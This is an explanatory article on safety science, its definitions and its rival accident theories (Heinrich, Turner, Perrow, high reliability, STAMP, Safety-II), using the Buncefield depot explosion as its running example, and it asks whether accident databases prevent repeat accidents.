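# Is Safety Science a Discipline, and Do Accident Databases Prevent Repeat Accidents?

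## What do safety science and accident databases set out to do?

Safety science is the study of how accidents arise and how people can prevent them. Its theories come from engineering, the physical sciences, epidemiology, sociology, psychology and anthropology, according to Sidney Dekker, who directs a safety science laboratory at Griffith University in Australia. He lists these fields in the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Global Concept* (2019), a chapter for safety professionals.

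An accident database has the same aim but a narrower method. It is a structured collection of reports on accidents and near misses, which regulators, companies or researchers keep so that others can learn from them. A malfunction database records component failures, which engineers use to estimate how often a part fails and to find faults common to many units. Both are based on the idea that many failures have happened before, somewhere else. *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood, Koutelos and colleagues, 2022) quotes Trevor Kletz, an early advocate of safety in the chemical industry, who held that industrial accidents happen because people fail to use knowledge they already have.

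### Accident, incident, hazard and risk

An accident at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, illustrates the basic terms. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to the depot's Tank 912. Staff followed the level on a gauge, and an independent switch was there to close the valves if the level rose too high. According to *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-hazard sites in England and Wales, the gauge stopped registering at 03:05 while the tank went on filling, so the three alarms that depended on the gauge stayed silent. The switch also failed, because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position and the installers had left the padlock off, thinking it was an anti-tamper device. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and a cloud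 of vapour spread to about 360 metres across before exploding just after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, in this case an overfilled petrol tank. An accident is an unintended event that causes serious harm or loss, such as the explosion. An incident, or near miss, is an unintended event that could have become an accident but did little or no harm. Tank 912 had a history of incidents in which its gauge stuck, with 14 in a little over three months. Supervisors had either freed the gauge themselves or called in the maintenance contractor.

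Risk combines two estimates. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, defines it as the probability that a hazard will lead to a harmful event, together with the severity of the harm that could follow. The two can change separately. A working switch makes an overflow less probable. The retaining wall around a tank has no effect on that probability, but it limits how far the fuel spreads and so how much damage it does. (At Buncefield the walls leaked as well.)

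Other sources use these terms differently. Some older writers on industrial safety counted events without any injury as accidents, and databases of AI failures use "incident" both for events that caused harm and for near misses.

### How explanations of accidents changed

H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance, gave the most influential early explanation of accidents in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He pictured an accident as a row of falling dominoes. Safety and Health Magazine's *Examining the foundation* lists the five: ancestry and social environment, fault of the person, an unsafe act or a mechanical or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Removing one domino keeps the ones after it standing. Heinrich attributed 88% of accidents to the unsafe acts of persons and 10% to unsafe machines or conditions, and he considered the remaining 2% unpreventable.

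These percentages came from about 75,000 case records, 12,000 from insurers' closed claims and 63,000 from plant owners, and were an early attempt to learn from a large store of accident records. Heinrich attributed each accident to either a person or a mechanical condition, never both. Manuele contrasts this with a Pennsylvania study of 91,773 cases from 1953, which allowed more than one cause. It found hazardous conditions in 92% of the non-fatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93%. On those figures, most of these injuries involved both, which Heinrich's method could not show. Manuele adds that insurance claim files seldom contain information on causes.

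Heinrich also estimated that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 events with no injury, and he concluded that the minor injuries hold the most valuable clues to causes. Much of the case for collecting near misses still relies on this reasoning. Manuele's evidence against a fixed ratio between small and large accidents is that, between 1999 and 2003, US workers' compensation claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. This doesn't make near misses worthless. Manuele accepts that frequent events may warn of severe ones where a source of high energy is present, as seems to be the case with the fourteen failures of the gauge on a petrol tank.

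A different approach grew out of American aerospace in the 1950s and 1960s. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Its new ballistic missiles had no pilots, but they had accidents too. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) reports that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of entering service. The designers of one silo's elevator had chosen counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface. They had not considered that, unless there was a war, the crew would have to lower the missile with the fuel still in it. In the first operation with a fuelled missile, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, when the missile fell.

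Until then, engineers usually followed a method they called "fly-fix-fly", in which they investigated each accident, removed its cause, and wrote the remedy into standards. Leveson grants that this method reduced repeat accidents with identical causes. But it could not prevent the first accident of each kind, and even one accident with a nuclear weapon would be unacceptable. The alternative, system safety, starts from hazards and looks for every way the whole system could reach them, beginning during design. The Air Force issued its first specification for such work in 1962, and a Department of Defense standard followed in 1969.

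The whole system matters because a hazard can arise even when no part has failed. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft destroyed by the interaction between its landing-leg sensors and engine-control software, though each worked as specified. A database of component failures would have had no entry about this interaction to warn the designers.

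The British sociologist Barry Turner shifted the search for causes to the organisation. He began with public inquiries into three disasters, including a 1973 fire that killed 50 people at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man where separate architects had designed the interior and exterior without coordinating their work. In *Man-made Disasters* (1978) he argued that a disaster has an "incubation period", often of years, during which events that contradict the organisation's beliefs about its hazards accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them, until something triggers the disaster. Bills, Costello and Cattani (2023) emphasise in *Barry Turner* that he thought such major disasters were foreseeable and preventable. They reproduce passages in which he attributes missed warning signs to rigid beliefs, smaller problems that hide bigger ones, ignored complaints from outsiders,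 and a reluctance to fear the worst.

Buncefield fits the description closely. The gauge had been sticking, and one supervisor had asked for a second back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. Staff had started using a small alarm clock as an extra reminder that tanks were nearly full, and the operations manager had offered to resign over the pressure of work.

None of these explanations has replaced the others. Wood and colleagues cite research that found investigators still concentrate on the people and equipment closest to the event, although most researchers now favour explanations that cover the whole system.

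### The learning loop

A failure in one place can help prevent a failure in another only if people complete a series of steps. Wood and colleagues list four: investigation, reporting of the findings, dissemination and implementation. Six steps are more useful for judging databases, because they separate the recommendation from the analysis and add a check at the end.

| Step | At a fuel depot | What a database contributes |
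|---|---|---|
| Report | A supervisor writes down that the gauge stuck | A standard form and a rule for which events count |
| Analyse | An engineer asks why it sticks and what else was wrong | Similar cases for comparison, and counts |
| Recommend | The engineer proposes a new gauge, or a cut-off that does not rely on one | Earlier recommendations for the same problem |
| Share | Other depots hear of the fault and the remedy | A searchable store, open to people outside the firm |
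| Carry out | The depot pays for the change and makes it | At most, a note of whether the work is finished |
| Check | Someone finds out later whether tanks still overfill | Later reports to set against the earlier ones |

A database helps most with sharing lessons and least with carrying them out. It also depends entirely on the first step, recording what went wrong. Buncefield had an electronic defect log, but supervisors did not use it consistently and were least likely to use it when a quick fix made the symptom go away. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge had stuck. Its 14 failures were not in the log, so no analysis of the log could have found the pattern.

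In the European chemical industry, the early steps have been required by law since 1982, when the Seveso Directive obliged operators to investigate major accidents and report them to the authorities. The authorities' findings go into a database now called eMARS. Wood and colleagues think the worst failures come later, in dissemination and implementation. They list four major accidents between 2013 and 2020, including the fertiliser explosion at West, Texas, that happened even though public reports on earlier accidents contained relevant lessons. These cases show that available lessons can go unused, but not how often, because a list of accidents leaves out every plant where somebody read the earlier report and acted on it.

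Checking whether a change has worked is difficult because a rise in reports may mean that there are more failures or that staff have become more willing to report them.

### Three levels of recurrence

People who say that an accident "happened again" can mean quite different things. This reference makes the following working distinction, which is not standard in the field.

The narrowest kind of recurrence is the same fault, as when the same gauge sticks again. A wider kind is the same hazard, as when another firm's tank overflows because an operator opened the wrong valve, although the gauge was working. A third kind is the same organisational pattern, in which managers or staff again override warnings to keep production going, whether or not a tank is involved. At Buncefield, pressure on storage space sometimes led supervisors to let the level rise past the gauge's highest alarm, and the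 COMAH Competent Authority concluded that keeping the process running had become the primary focus. An Atlas missile silo had hardly any components in common with Buncefield, but some four decades earlier its crew had also continued a test against the safety engineer's advice, although all the signs pointed to a dangerous concentration of oxygen. The fire destroyed the missile.

A database can succeed at one of these levels and fail at another. If reports of sticking gauges lead the manufacturer to redesign the gauge, that fault stops recurring and the database looks like a success to anyone counting repeats, but tanks still overflow for other reasons. Something similar happened in 1999, when a Titan IV rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit, at a cost of more than $1.2 billion. According to Leveson, the risk analysts had considered only problems from earlier launches. They rated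 the critical step of generating constants for the flight software as low risk because it had never caused trouble, and that step contributed to the loss.

At the widest level, the Competent Authority found no new lessons from Buncefield about preventing major accidents, only principles that the industry had known for some time.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Why repairs so often stop at the narrowest level is a question that the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön took up in the 1970s. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, explains their idea with a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit corrects the temperature whenever it drifts, and that is single-loop learning, because the setting itself never comes into question. Double-loop learning would be for the thermostat to ask whether 68 is the right setting.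 (The "loop" here is a path of correction inside one organisation, and has nothing to do with the six steps above.)

In a plant, single-loop learning means fixing the part that broke, while double-loop learning means changing the policy that let it break, such as a decision to cut the maintenance budget. Freeing the gauge on Tank 912 was single-loop learning, and installing a better gauge would have been too. Double-loop learning would have meant asking why the depot kept filling a tank whose gauge nobody trusted. Asking that might have revealed that staff understood two of the three pipelines to take priority, for fear of a financial penalty if anyone slowed them.

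Argyris thought that most organisations suppress this second kind of inquiry, often without realising it, and that their information systems support only the first. In one of his examples, the top managers of a newspaper were competing with one another and put their faith in a tighter financial information system. A year after they got it, certain errors had disappeared, but the harder ones remained and the new system hid them. This single case, told by the consultant who had predicted its outcome, illustrates his argument more than it proves it. Wood and colleagues similarly claim that most of the lessons in chemical accident databases are single-loop, though they give no count. Their example is a leak whose recorded cause is a failed pump seal. The entry may be accurate, but a reader will learn nothing from it about inspection, operating practice or whether the pump suited the job.

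Single-loop learning is sometimes enough. A rule that every petrol tank must have a working, independent cut-off would prevent many overflows, whatever their causes, even if nobody examined the priorities of the firms involved. It would do much less to stop people from habitually overriding warnings.

### The two questions

One question is whether safety science is a single discipline whose members share terms, theories and tests. The other is whether recording and sharing failures stops them from happening again, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted.

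The two questions are linked because the lesson a reader draws from an accident record depends on the reader's theory of accidents. A follower of Heinrich who reads the Buncefield file will want to retrain the supervisors who relied on the alarms. A system safety engineer will want a design that stops the flow when a gauge sticks. A reader of Turner will ask why nobody recorded the gauge's 14 failures in the defect log or told the operations manager about them. Each remedy takes money and attention that the depot could spend on the others. A depot manager has no sound way to choose unless somebody has tested the theories behind these remedies.

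## How has safety science been defined, and do its members agree?

The depot manager's choice would be easier if the people proposing the remedies belonged to one discipline, because members of a discipline usually have an accepted way to settle who is right. No authority decides what counts as a discipline, but the usual tests are whether a field's members study the same object, use the same terms, accept the same methods and share a body of theory, and whether they form a community with its own institutions, such as departments, journals and degrees. A field can meet some of these tests and fail others. Astrologers, for example, had teachers, textbooks and an agreed vocabulary for centuries, but no method for showing that one of them was wrong.

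Safety science has the institutions of a discipline. One of its core journals began in 1976 as the *Journal of Occupational Accidents* and took the name *Safety Science* in 1991. Goerlandt, Li and Reniers (2022), in *Collaboration networks evolution of Safety Science from 1976 to 2019*, count 314 papers in the journal's first 15 years and an average of 240 a year between 2008 and 2019. Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands has had a safety science group since 1978, and China has classed the field as a discipline since 1992. Even so, people who work in safety and security sciences describe them in TU Delft's *History of Safety Science* as "still on the fringe of formal scientific recognition".

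### Attempts at a definition

The Delft group started from a way of working. In *Safety science, a founding fathers' retrospection* (2017), three of its founders, Stoop, de Kroes and Hale, name the three cornerstones of 1978 as interdisciplinarity, a problem-solving orientation and a systems approach. At a fuel depot, this means that an engineer and a psychologist work together on the same overflow, start from a harm somebody wants to prevent rather than a gap in a theory, and look at the tank, the operators and the firm as parts of one whole.

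A group that studied urban flooding or hospital waiting lists could adopt all three cornerstones, so they do not distinguish safety science from other subjects. The Delft group knew it had to justify a separate discipline. Hale and de Kroes ask whether one added anything to what the technical faculties already taught in *System in safety*, their paper on the first ten years of the Delft chair. They compare this with the argument inside companies and governments over whether to have a separate safety department. Decades later the faculties were still working separately. Pieter van Gelder, a professor of safety science there, told TU Delft that safety work at the university had until recently consisted of "separate islands", and the director of its safety institute now calls it "more like an archipelago".

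In 1992 China's national standard for classifying disciplines listed safety science at the first level, alongside mathematics and physics. *Critical Examination of Safety Science* (2004), from the China University of Mining and Technology in Beijing, defines the field as the study of accidents, incidents and near misses across human activities, with the aim of preventing all accidents and controlling the losses they cause. This definition marks off a subject more clearly than the Delft cornerstones do. The national listing did not guarantee agreement among researchers, though, and twelve years later the Beijing paper was still proposing six basic concepts and three axioms that might give the field a structure.

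Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, defines the discipline separately from the process that generates its knowledge in *What is safety science?* (2014), which neither of the definitions above does. The discipline and the process can each exist without the other. For example, a university may have a safety department whose members cannot reliably find out whether a second cut-off switch reduces overflows, while an engineer who has never heard of safety science may find out by testing switches.

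Aven also wants researchers to take a broader view of uncertainty. *What is safety?* (Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, 2025) summarises his argument that calling safety the opposite of risk is too simple if risk means only a calculated probability. For example, two depot operators might each expect one overflow in 10,000 fills, one relying on years of its own records and the other on a supplier's brochure. The probabilities are equal, but the second operator knows much less about how safe its depot is.

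Aven's paper appeared in a 2014 special issue of *Safety Science*, which the editors planned because they thought the field paid too little attention to its own foundations. In their introduction, *The foundations of safety science*, Le Coze, Pettersen and Reiman (2014) call the field a "messy place". It has plenty of empirical work, models, metaphors and theories, they write, but few established criteria for judging whether any of it is valid across disciplines and industries. *Addressing the foundations of safety science* also argues that there is no single standard for doing safety research, and that researchers' conclusions about managing safety depend on philosophical assumptions they seldom examine. For example, one researcher might compare overflow rates at depots with and without a checklist, while another might spend months with the operators of one depot to learn how they understand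 their gauges. If the two reach opposite conclusions about checklists, the field has no agreed rule for weighing one result against the other.

Stoop and colleagues wrote their retrospection in reply to this special issue. They see an identity crisis in occupational safety and the social sciences, and they draw largely on transport engineering to answer it. In that field, investigators study a crash and designers change the vehicle or the road in response. To the cornerstones of 1978 they add a full supply of information, engineering design methods, and several kinds of intervention. Their conclusion is more modest than the founding plan. They ask each contributing discipline to recognise the validity of the others' approaches, and they describe safety science as a distinct "multidisciplinary activity". Mutual recognition would reduce conflict between engineers and sociologists, but it wouldn't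 help a depot manager choose between their conflicting advice.

Dekker (2019), in *The Science of Safety*, places the field on the other side of this divide. He reviews its theories decade by decade from the 1900s to the 2010s, and concludes that their basis is "preliminary and flawed" but that safety has the status of a social science. He finds that most of the theories are presented as being about the system in which people work but end up targeting the people. An engineer might object that the Mars Polar Lander was lost through an interaction between sensors and software, which few social scientists could have found. Dekker could fairly reply that everyone else also missed it because of how people had organised the design work.

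### How engineering, organisation and policy are meant to join

The best-known plan for combining these disciplines comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he divided the control of a hazard into six levels, from government at the top to the physical work at the bottom. Laws, policies and instructions pass down, and reports on what is happening pass up. A failure can involve every level, as in a hypothetical overflow at a petrol depot.

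| Level | What happened there | Who usually studies it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Ministers cut the safety inspectorate's budget | Political scientists, lawyers, economists |
| Regulators and associations | Inspectors visit every five years and no longer every year | Lawyers, economists, sociologists |
| Company | The board closes a second depot, so the remaining tanks run fuller | Economists, organisational sociologists |
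| Management | The site manager puts off replacing a gauge until the next budget | Management researchers, industrial engineers |
| Staff | Operators free the gauge by hand and stop reporting that it sticks | Psychologists, human factors specialists |
| Work | The gauge sticks, the alarm stays silent and petrol runs over | Mechanical, chemical and electrical engineers |

Each decision might look reasonable to the person who made it. The board closed a depot because nobody had told it that the tanks at the other one were hard to control. The operators had stopped reporting problems with the gauge, and inspectors who might have noticed came too seldom. Rasmussen complained that researchers study one level at a time, although decisions at each level set the conditions for the one below. A psychologist who examined only the operators would recommend better reporting, which might achieve little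 if the site manager had no money for a new gauge.

It is harder to combine findings from different levels than to identify the levels. Suppose an engineer estimates that the gauge sticks once in 50 fills, and a sociologist reports that operators no longer regard this as worth mentioning. Someone deciding whether to spend money on a new gauge or on more frequent inspections needs to combine the two findings, but one is a frequency and the other describes what people take for granted. Rasmussen identified where the disciplines have to meet. A common method for use at those points would do much to make safety science a single discipline, but the 2014 special issue's editors did not think the field had such a method.

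### Can science study an absence?

In *Is safety a subject for science?*, another paper in the special issue, the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel (2014) questions whether science can study safety at all, leaving aside whether the field is a proper science. He argues that people conventionally define safety by what happens when it is missing, but a lack of accidents is a non-event, which nobody can observe. He concludes that researchers should define safety by what happens when it is present, and study situations in which nothing goes wrong.

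The premise that safety is defined as an absence is only partly right. When Raheemy and colleagues asked North American respondents what safety is, just 2% called it the absence of harm, accidents or injuries, although 24% called it the prevention of such events. Another 14% already defined it as the presence of controls or the capacity to cope with failure. Hollnagel has a better case about what organisations measure. In slides from a talk, Hollnagel (2017) complains that they analyse rare failures but seldom count the times something goes well, so they know almost nothing about why things usually go well.

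The premise about observation is weaker. People can count the fills at a depot and the overflows among them, even though they can't watch an overflow fail to happen. Most of the fills in the denominator of that rate are occasions when nothing went wrong. Doctors similarly report deaths per thousand operations, and reliability engineers report failures per million hours of running, without concluding that survival or reliability lies outside science.

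A record with no accidents can still put an upper limit on the chance of one. If each tank fill at a depot has the same small chance *p* of ending in an overflow, independently of the others, then the chance of *n* fills in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians use as an upper limit with 95% confidence. After 300 fills without an overflow, the depot can be 95% confident that the chance of an overflow is below about one in 100 per fill. It would need about three million such fills to show that the chance is below one in a million.

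Hollnagel has a point about that last figure. A single site will never collect enough clean fills to show that a catastrophe is as unlikely as it should be, and a clean record can owe a lot to luck. Raheemy and colleagues cite earlier work led by Hallowell that found injury rates too unstable to be useful for nearly all business decisions. But larger samples can reduce this shortage of data, so it does not show that science cannot study an absence.

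Researchers should therefore study successes alongside failures. If nine out of ten overflows happen at night, this suggests that night work is more dangerous only if fewer than nine out of ten deliveries arrive at night. Epidemiologists compare sick people with healthy ones for the same reason, and researchers can't make that comparison with a file that contains only accidents. Hollnagel goes further and says that safety science should focus on situations where nothing goes wrong. But researchers can't sort fills into those that went right and those that went wrong without first deciding which events they want to avoid, so they still need the definition he rejects. Ordinary success can also hide a hazard. Someone who watched thousands of normal fills at Buncefield might never have noticed that the back-up switch lacked its padlock, because normal fills didn't depend on the switch.

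Hollnagel built a wider theory, Safety-II, on this argument. Leveson (2020, *Safety III*) and Cooper (2020, *The Emperor has no clothes*) have since disputed the theory.

### Do people in the field mean the same thing by safety?

Raheemy and colleagues asked people in and around the profession one open question, "what is safety?", and sorted the 518 answers by theme. The most common theme, prevention, accounted for only 24% of answers, followed by the condition of being or feeling protected (21%), managing hazards (19%), the presence of controls or capacity (14%) and managing risk (12%). Smaller groups called safety a matter of responsibility (5%) or continuous improvement (3%).

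These differences can matter in practice. A tank that has not overflowed in ten years, but whose gauge has been broken for the last two, is safe if safety means the absence of accidents and unsafe if it means the presence of controls. An international guide for writers of standards defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and under that definition the answer depends on who decides what is acceptable.

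However, the survey is a weak test of whether safety scientists agree. Respondents volunteered after seeing the question on the internal network or LinkedIn page of the organisation that ran the survey. Most worked in North American construction, utilities, or oil and gas. Just over half were safety professionals, and only nine of the 518 were academics. The question was also open-ended, so people may have mentioned whatever came to mind first. A person who answers "managing hazards" may agree entirely with one who answers "preventing injuries", since managing hazards is how people prevent injuries. Raheemy and colleagues accept that their themes are not mutually exclusive and may complement one another.

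Researchers' publications are better evidence of their views. Raheemy and colleagues list eleven definitions from the literature, ranging from "zero harm" to the preservation of positive value. Blokland and Reniers (2019), in *An ontological and semantic foundation for safety and security science*, also find no commonly accepted definitions of risk, safety and security. They note that Spanish, German, Chinese and several other languages use one word for both safety and security. In practice, they are concerned with industrial parks, where a fire at one chemical plant can start another at its neighbour, so the managers of both plants need to mean the same thing by an acceptable risk. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, reports that disputes between rival schools of safety research are often criticised for lacking precise definitions of their core concepts.

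Attempts to agree on safety terms have tended to produce more definitions. Blokland and Reniers propose a new set based on people's objectives. They favour a view in which risk can be positive as well as negative, which conflicts with Manuele's definition of risk as concerning only harm. In 1996, two centres working with the World Health Organization began looking for a common definition of safety. The resulting definition covered both measurable harm and people's sense of being safe, but according to Raheemy and colleagues, many injury prevention programmes continued to concentrate on the measurable part, such as injury rates.

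Raheemy and colleagues argue that every scientific discipline is founded on accepted definitions, because without them researchers cannot test one another's hypotheses or repeat one another's studies. They point to astronomers, whose international union adopted a formal definition of a planet and reclassified Pluto, and they regret that safety researchers have no such body. The example partly undermines their case, because astronomers had been predicting the positions of planets for centuries before they adopted that definition, and could check each prediction by looking at the sky. Safety researchers could also make progress while leaving the word "safety" vague, provided that they agreed on what to count in each study, such as overflows, which are easier to define than safety.

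### A core community and many visitors

Collaboration between researchers is easier to measure than agreement. Goerlandt and colleagues took all 4,004 research and review papers that *Safety Science* and its predecessor published between 1976 and 2019, and linked every pair of authors who had written one together. They then looked for the largest group of authors who were all connected through chains of joint papers.

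| Period | Authors | Largest connected group | Share of authors | Authors with one paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1990 | 344 | 14 | 4% | 80% |
| 1991–2007 | 1,377 | 90 | 7% | 83% |
| 2008–2019 | 6,595 | 1,449 | 22% | 79% |

A community has clearly formed. In the 1980s the journal's most active authors worked in small, separate groups on subjects such as slippery floors, ladders and cranes. By the 2010s most of the leading researchers belonged to one large network, and their most influential work had moved towards psychology, management and accident theory. Yet more than three-quarters of the authors in the latest period were outside the largest group, and the share who published only once had hardly changed in four decades. Goerlandt and colleagues suggest that many of these people are graduate students who left research, or engineers and psychologists with a passing interest in safety.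 They wonder how aware such occasional authors are of the field's competing theories.

Goerlandt and colleagues also report that the network's density, the share of all possible pairs of authors who have written together, fell from 0.005 to 0.001. They take this to mean that the authors as a whole became less integrated, but density would have fallen in almost any growing field. It equals the average number of co-authors divided by the number of other authors in the network, and while that average rose from 1.6 to 3.9, the number of authors grew nineteenfold. One-time authors do not prove that a discipline is weak either, because they are common in every science and the study has no comparison with a medical or physics journal. The study also covers only one journal, while safety researchers publish in many.

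The community is also unusual in that practitioners strongly influence researchers. *Occupational health and safety management in organizations*, a review of the research literature, argues that the growing number of specialists has shifted the emphasis from scholarship towards policy and practice. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* argues that the research has had only a marginal effect on practice or theory.

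### Different industries, different causes

Agreement on theory is the hardest test, and the mapping studies show the clearest sign of division there. *The landscape of safety management systems research* (Goerlandt, Li and Reniers, 2022) examines 2,283 publications on safety management systems, the procedures by which an organisation plans, measures and controls its safety. It groups works that other papers often cite together, on the reasoning that they share a body of ideas, and maps which keywords occur together.

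Researchers in different industries explain accidents differently. Construction researchers rely on Heinrich, and much of their work examines why workers act unsafely. Researchers in the chemical and other process industries concentrate on near misses and human error, and their ideas are closer to those of James Reason, a British psychologist who traced accidents to weaknesses in several layers of an organisation's defences. Patient safety researchers have recently favoured Hollnagel's view of safety as a capacity to succeed. Food safety research is almost separate from the rest, and deals with microbes and a method for finding the steps in production where producers can stop contamination.

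Some of this variety is to be expected, since a theory that suits bacteria in cheese may be useless for falls from scaffolding. It is less obvious why people who treat patients should need a different general account of error from people who pour concrete. If the difference reflected evidence, there would be studies that tested both Heinrich's and Hollnagel's explanations on the same hospital wards or building sites and found that each did better in its own industry. The citation maps show only which ideas each group of researchers draws on, not whether such studies exist, and a group may have inherited its ideas from its teachers or regulators.

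### Would medicine pass the same tests?

Medicine would fail a strict requirement for a shared theory and an agreed definition. Doctors draw on biology, chemistry, psychology and statistics, and a surgeon and a psychiatrist share little theory. Doctors have no settled definition of health either. The World Health Organization's definition, which requires complete physical, mental and social well-being, has had critics since 1948. Environmental science would do worse, because its chemists, ecologists and economists work on a shared set of problems, much as the Delft founders intended for safety, but take most of their theories from their original disciplines. Few people conclude that either field is unscientific, so the lack of a shared theory or an agreed definition should not count heavily against safety science.

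Safety science compares less well with medicine and environmental science on method. Two cardiologists who disagree about a drug will usually accept that a large randomised trial should settle the matter, even if they hold different beliefs about how the drug works. Environmental scientists have no single such test, but they can often settle a dispute with methods from one of their parent disciplines. If they disagree about whether a river contains lead, a chemist can measure it.

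Safety researchers can do this too when a question concerns only one level of Rasmussen's hierarchy. A metallurgist, for example, can establish why a valve cracked. This approach helps much less with claims that span several levels, such as the claim that cutting an inspectorate's budget makes a tank more likely to overflow, because no single parent discipline covers both budgets and tanks. A separate science of safety would be most useful for these claims, but its members have the fewest agreed ways of showing one another to be wrong about them.

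## Are the field's theories tested against each other?

Four bodies of theory dominate the debate about why hazardous organisations have accidents: normal accident theory, high reliability theory, Leveson's STAMP, and resilience engineering with its offshoot Safety-II. Some of their advice conflicts. Each also describes a mechanism, so each should yield predictions that researchers could test against those of the others.

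### Normal accident theory

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. Perrow built a theory from this case, and in *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on that theory, he counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone, but nobody had foreseen how they would interact.

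Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property, because trouble in one stage can appear in the other. An assembly line is more "linear", because a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. The second property is tight coupling, which means that steps must follow a fixed order without delay and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The two properties form the axes of a grid.

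| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities |

A normal accident, which Perrow also calls a system accident, requires both unexpected interactions and tight coupling. Small failures interact in ways that baffle the operators, and tight coupling spreads the damage before they can work out what is happening. A university has plenty of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow thinks systems with both properties will eventually have such accidents, though rarely, however hard people try to prevent them.

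The two properties also require opposite forms of control. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because only the operators near the trouble can make sense of an unexpected interaction. Perrow doubts that an organisation can provide both at once. If a system could kill hundreds of people in one accident, he would have its owners redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled, scale it back or abandon it.

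### High reliability organisations

The political scientist Todd La Porte, the management researcher Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work but rarely had disasters, including two US Navy aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. They concluded that such organisations escape Perrow's dilemma. In Haavik's summary, leaders set the premises for decisions centrally and leave the decisions to the people on the spot. On a carrier, the chain of command sets the goals and the training, but even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing.

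The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later listed the habits they thought made this possible, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations. High reliability theory predicts that organisations with these habits will avoid serious accidents even when their work is complex and tightly coupled, which Perrow denies.

The carrier may not be a fair test of that claim. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that the sailor can only call off a landing, which is almost always safe when there is little other traffic. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Local control may therefore work only where there is a simple action that is safe for everyone, which is a narrower claim than the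 original and easier to test.

Leveson and colleagues also deny that the organisations in these studies were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. If that is right, the good record of air traffic control is consistent with Perrow's theory.

The researchers' choice of cases is also a problem, because they selected organisations for their good records and then looked for shared habits. Organisations with bad records might have the same habits. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any surviving organisation would qualify. A plant that could explode at any second has 86,400 opportunities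 a day, so it could explode once a day and still meet this definition.

### STAMP

Leveson introduced STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in 2004. She thinks Perrow and the high reliability researchers both picture an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes the next to break. STAMP instead treats safety as a problem of control.

The first is the safety constraint, a limit that the system must never break, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. The second is the control structure, the hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that enforces the constraints through instructions and reports, much as in Rasmussen's six levels. The third is the process model, a controller's picture of the thing it controls. A controller may be a person or software, and a controller with a wrong picture can give a dangerous command while working exactly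 as designed. An accident happens when the control structure does not enforce the constraints, whether or not any component has failed.

Dulac and colleagues apply STAMP to an outbreak of contaminated water at Walkerton, in Ontario, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water. Private companies took over the testing, but no rule required them to report bacteria to the ministries, so officials no longer received the information they needed to supervise the water supply. An investigator who asked only which part had failed might miss this gap in reporting. STAMP predicts that restoring the reports would make outbreaks less likely, even if the next contamination had a different source.

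STAMP also leads to a more hopeful conclusion than Perrow's. Dulac and colleagues agree with him that back-up equipment adds complexity and can itself cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But other safety measures often make a system simpler. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to interact, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires.

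Perrow also recommends simpler and looser designs, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Dulac and colleagues think such designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while Perrow expects them to be much less efficient. This is largely a question about engineering costs, and the answer may differ between a reactor and a chemical plant.

### Resilience engineering and Safety-II

Hollnagel, David Woods and other researchers developed resilience engineering from the study of how people and machines adjust to change. They define resilience as an organisation's ability to keep or regain a stable state after a major mishap or under continuous stress. In their account, conditions at work always vary and procedures never fit them completely, so people adapt. These adaptations usually make the work succeed, but occasionally they combine to cause an accident. This account is the basis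 of Safety-II, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. Safety-II predicts that an organisation will gain more from understanding and supporting these everyday adjustments than from tightening its rules.

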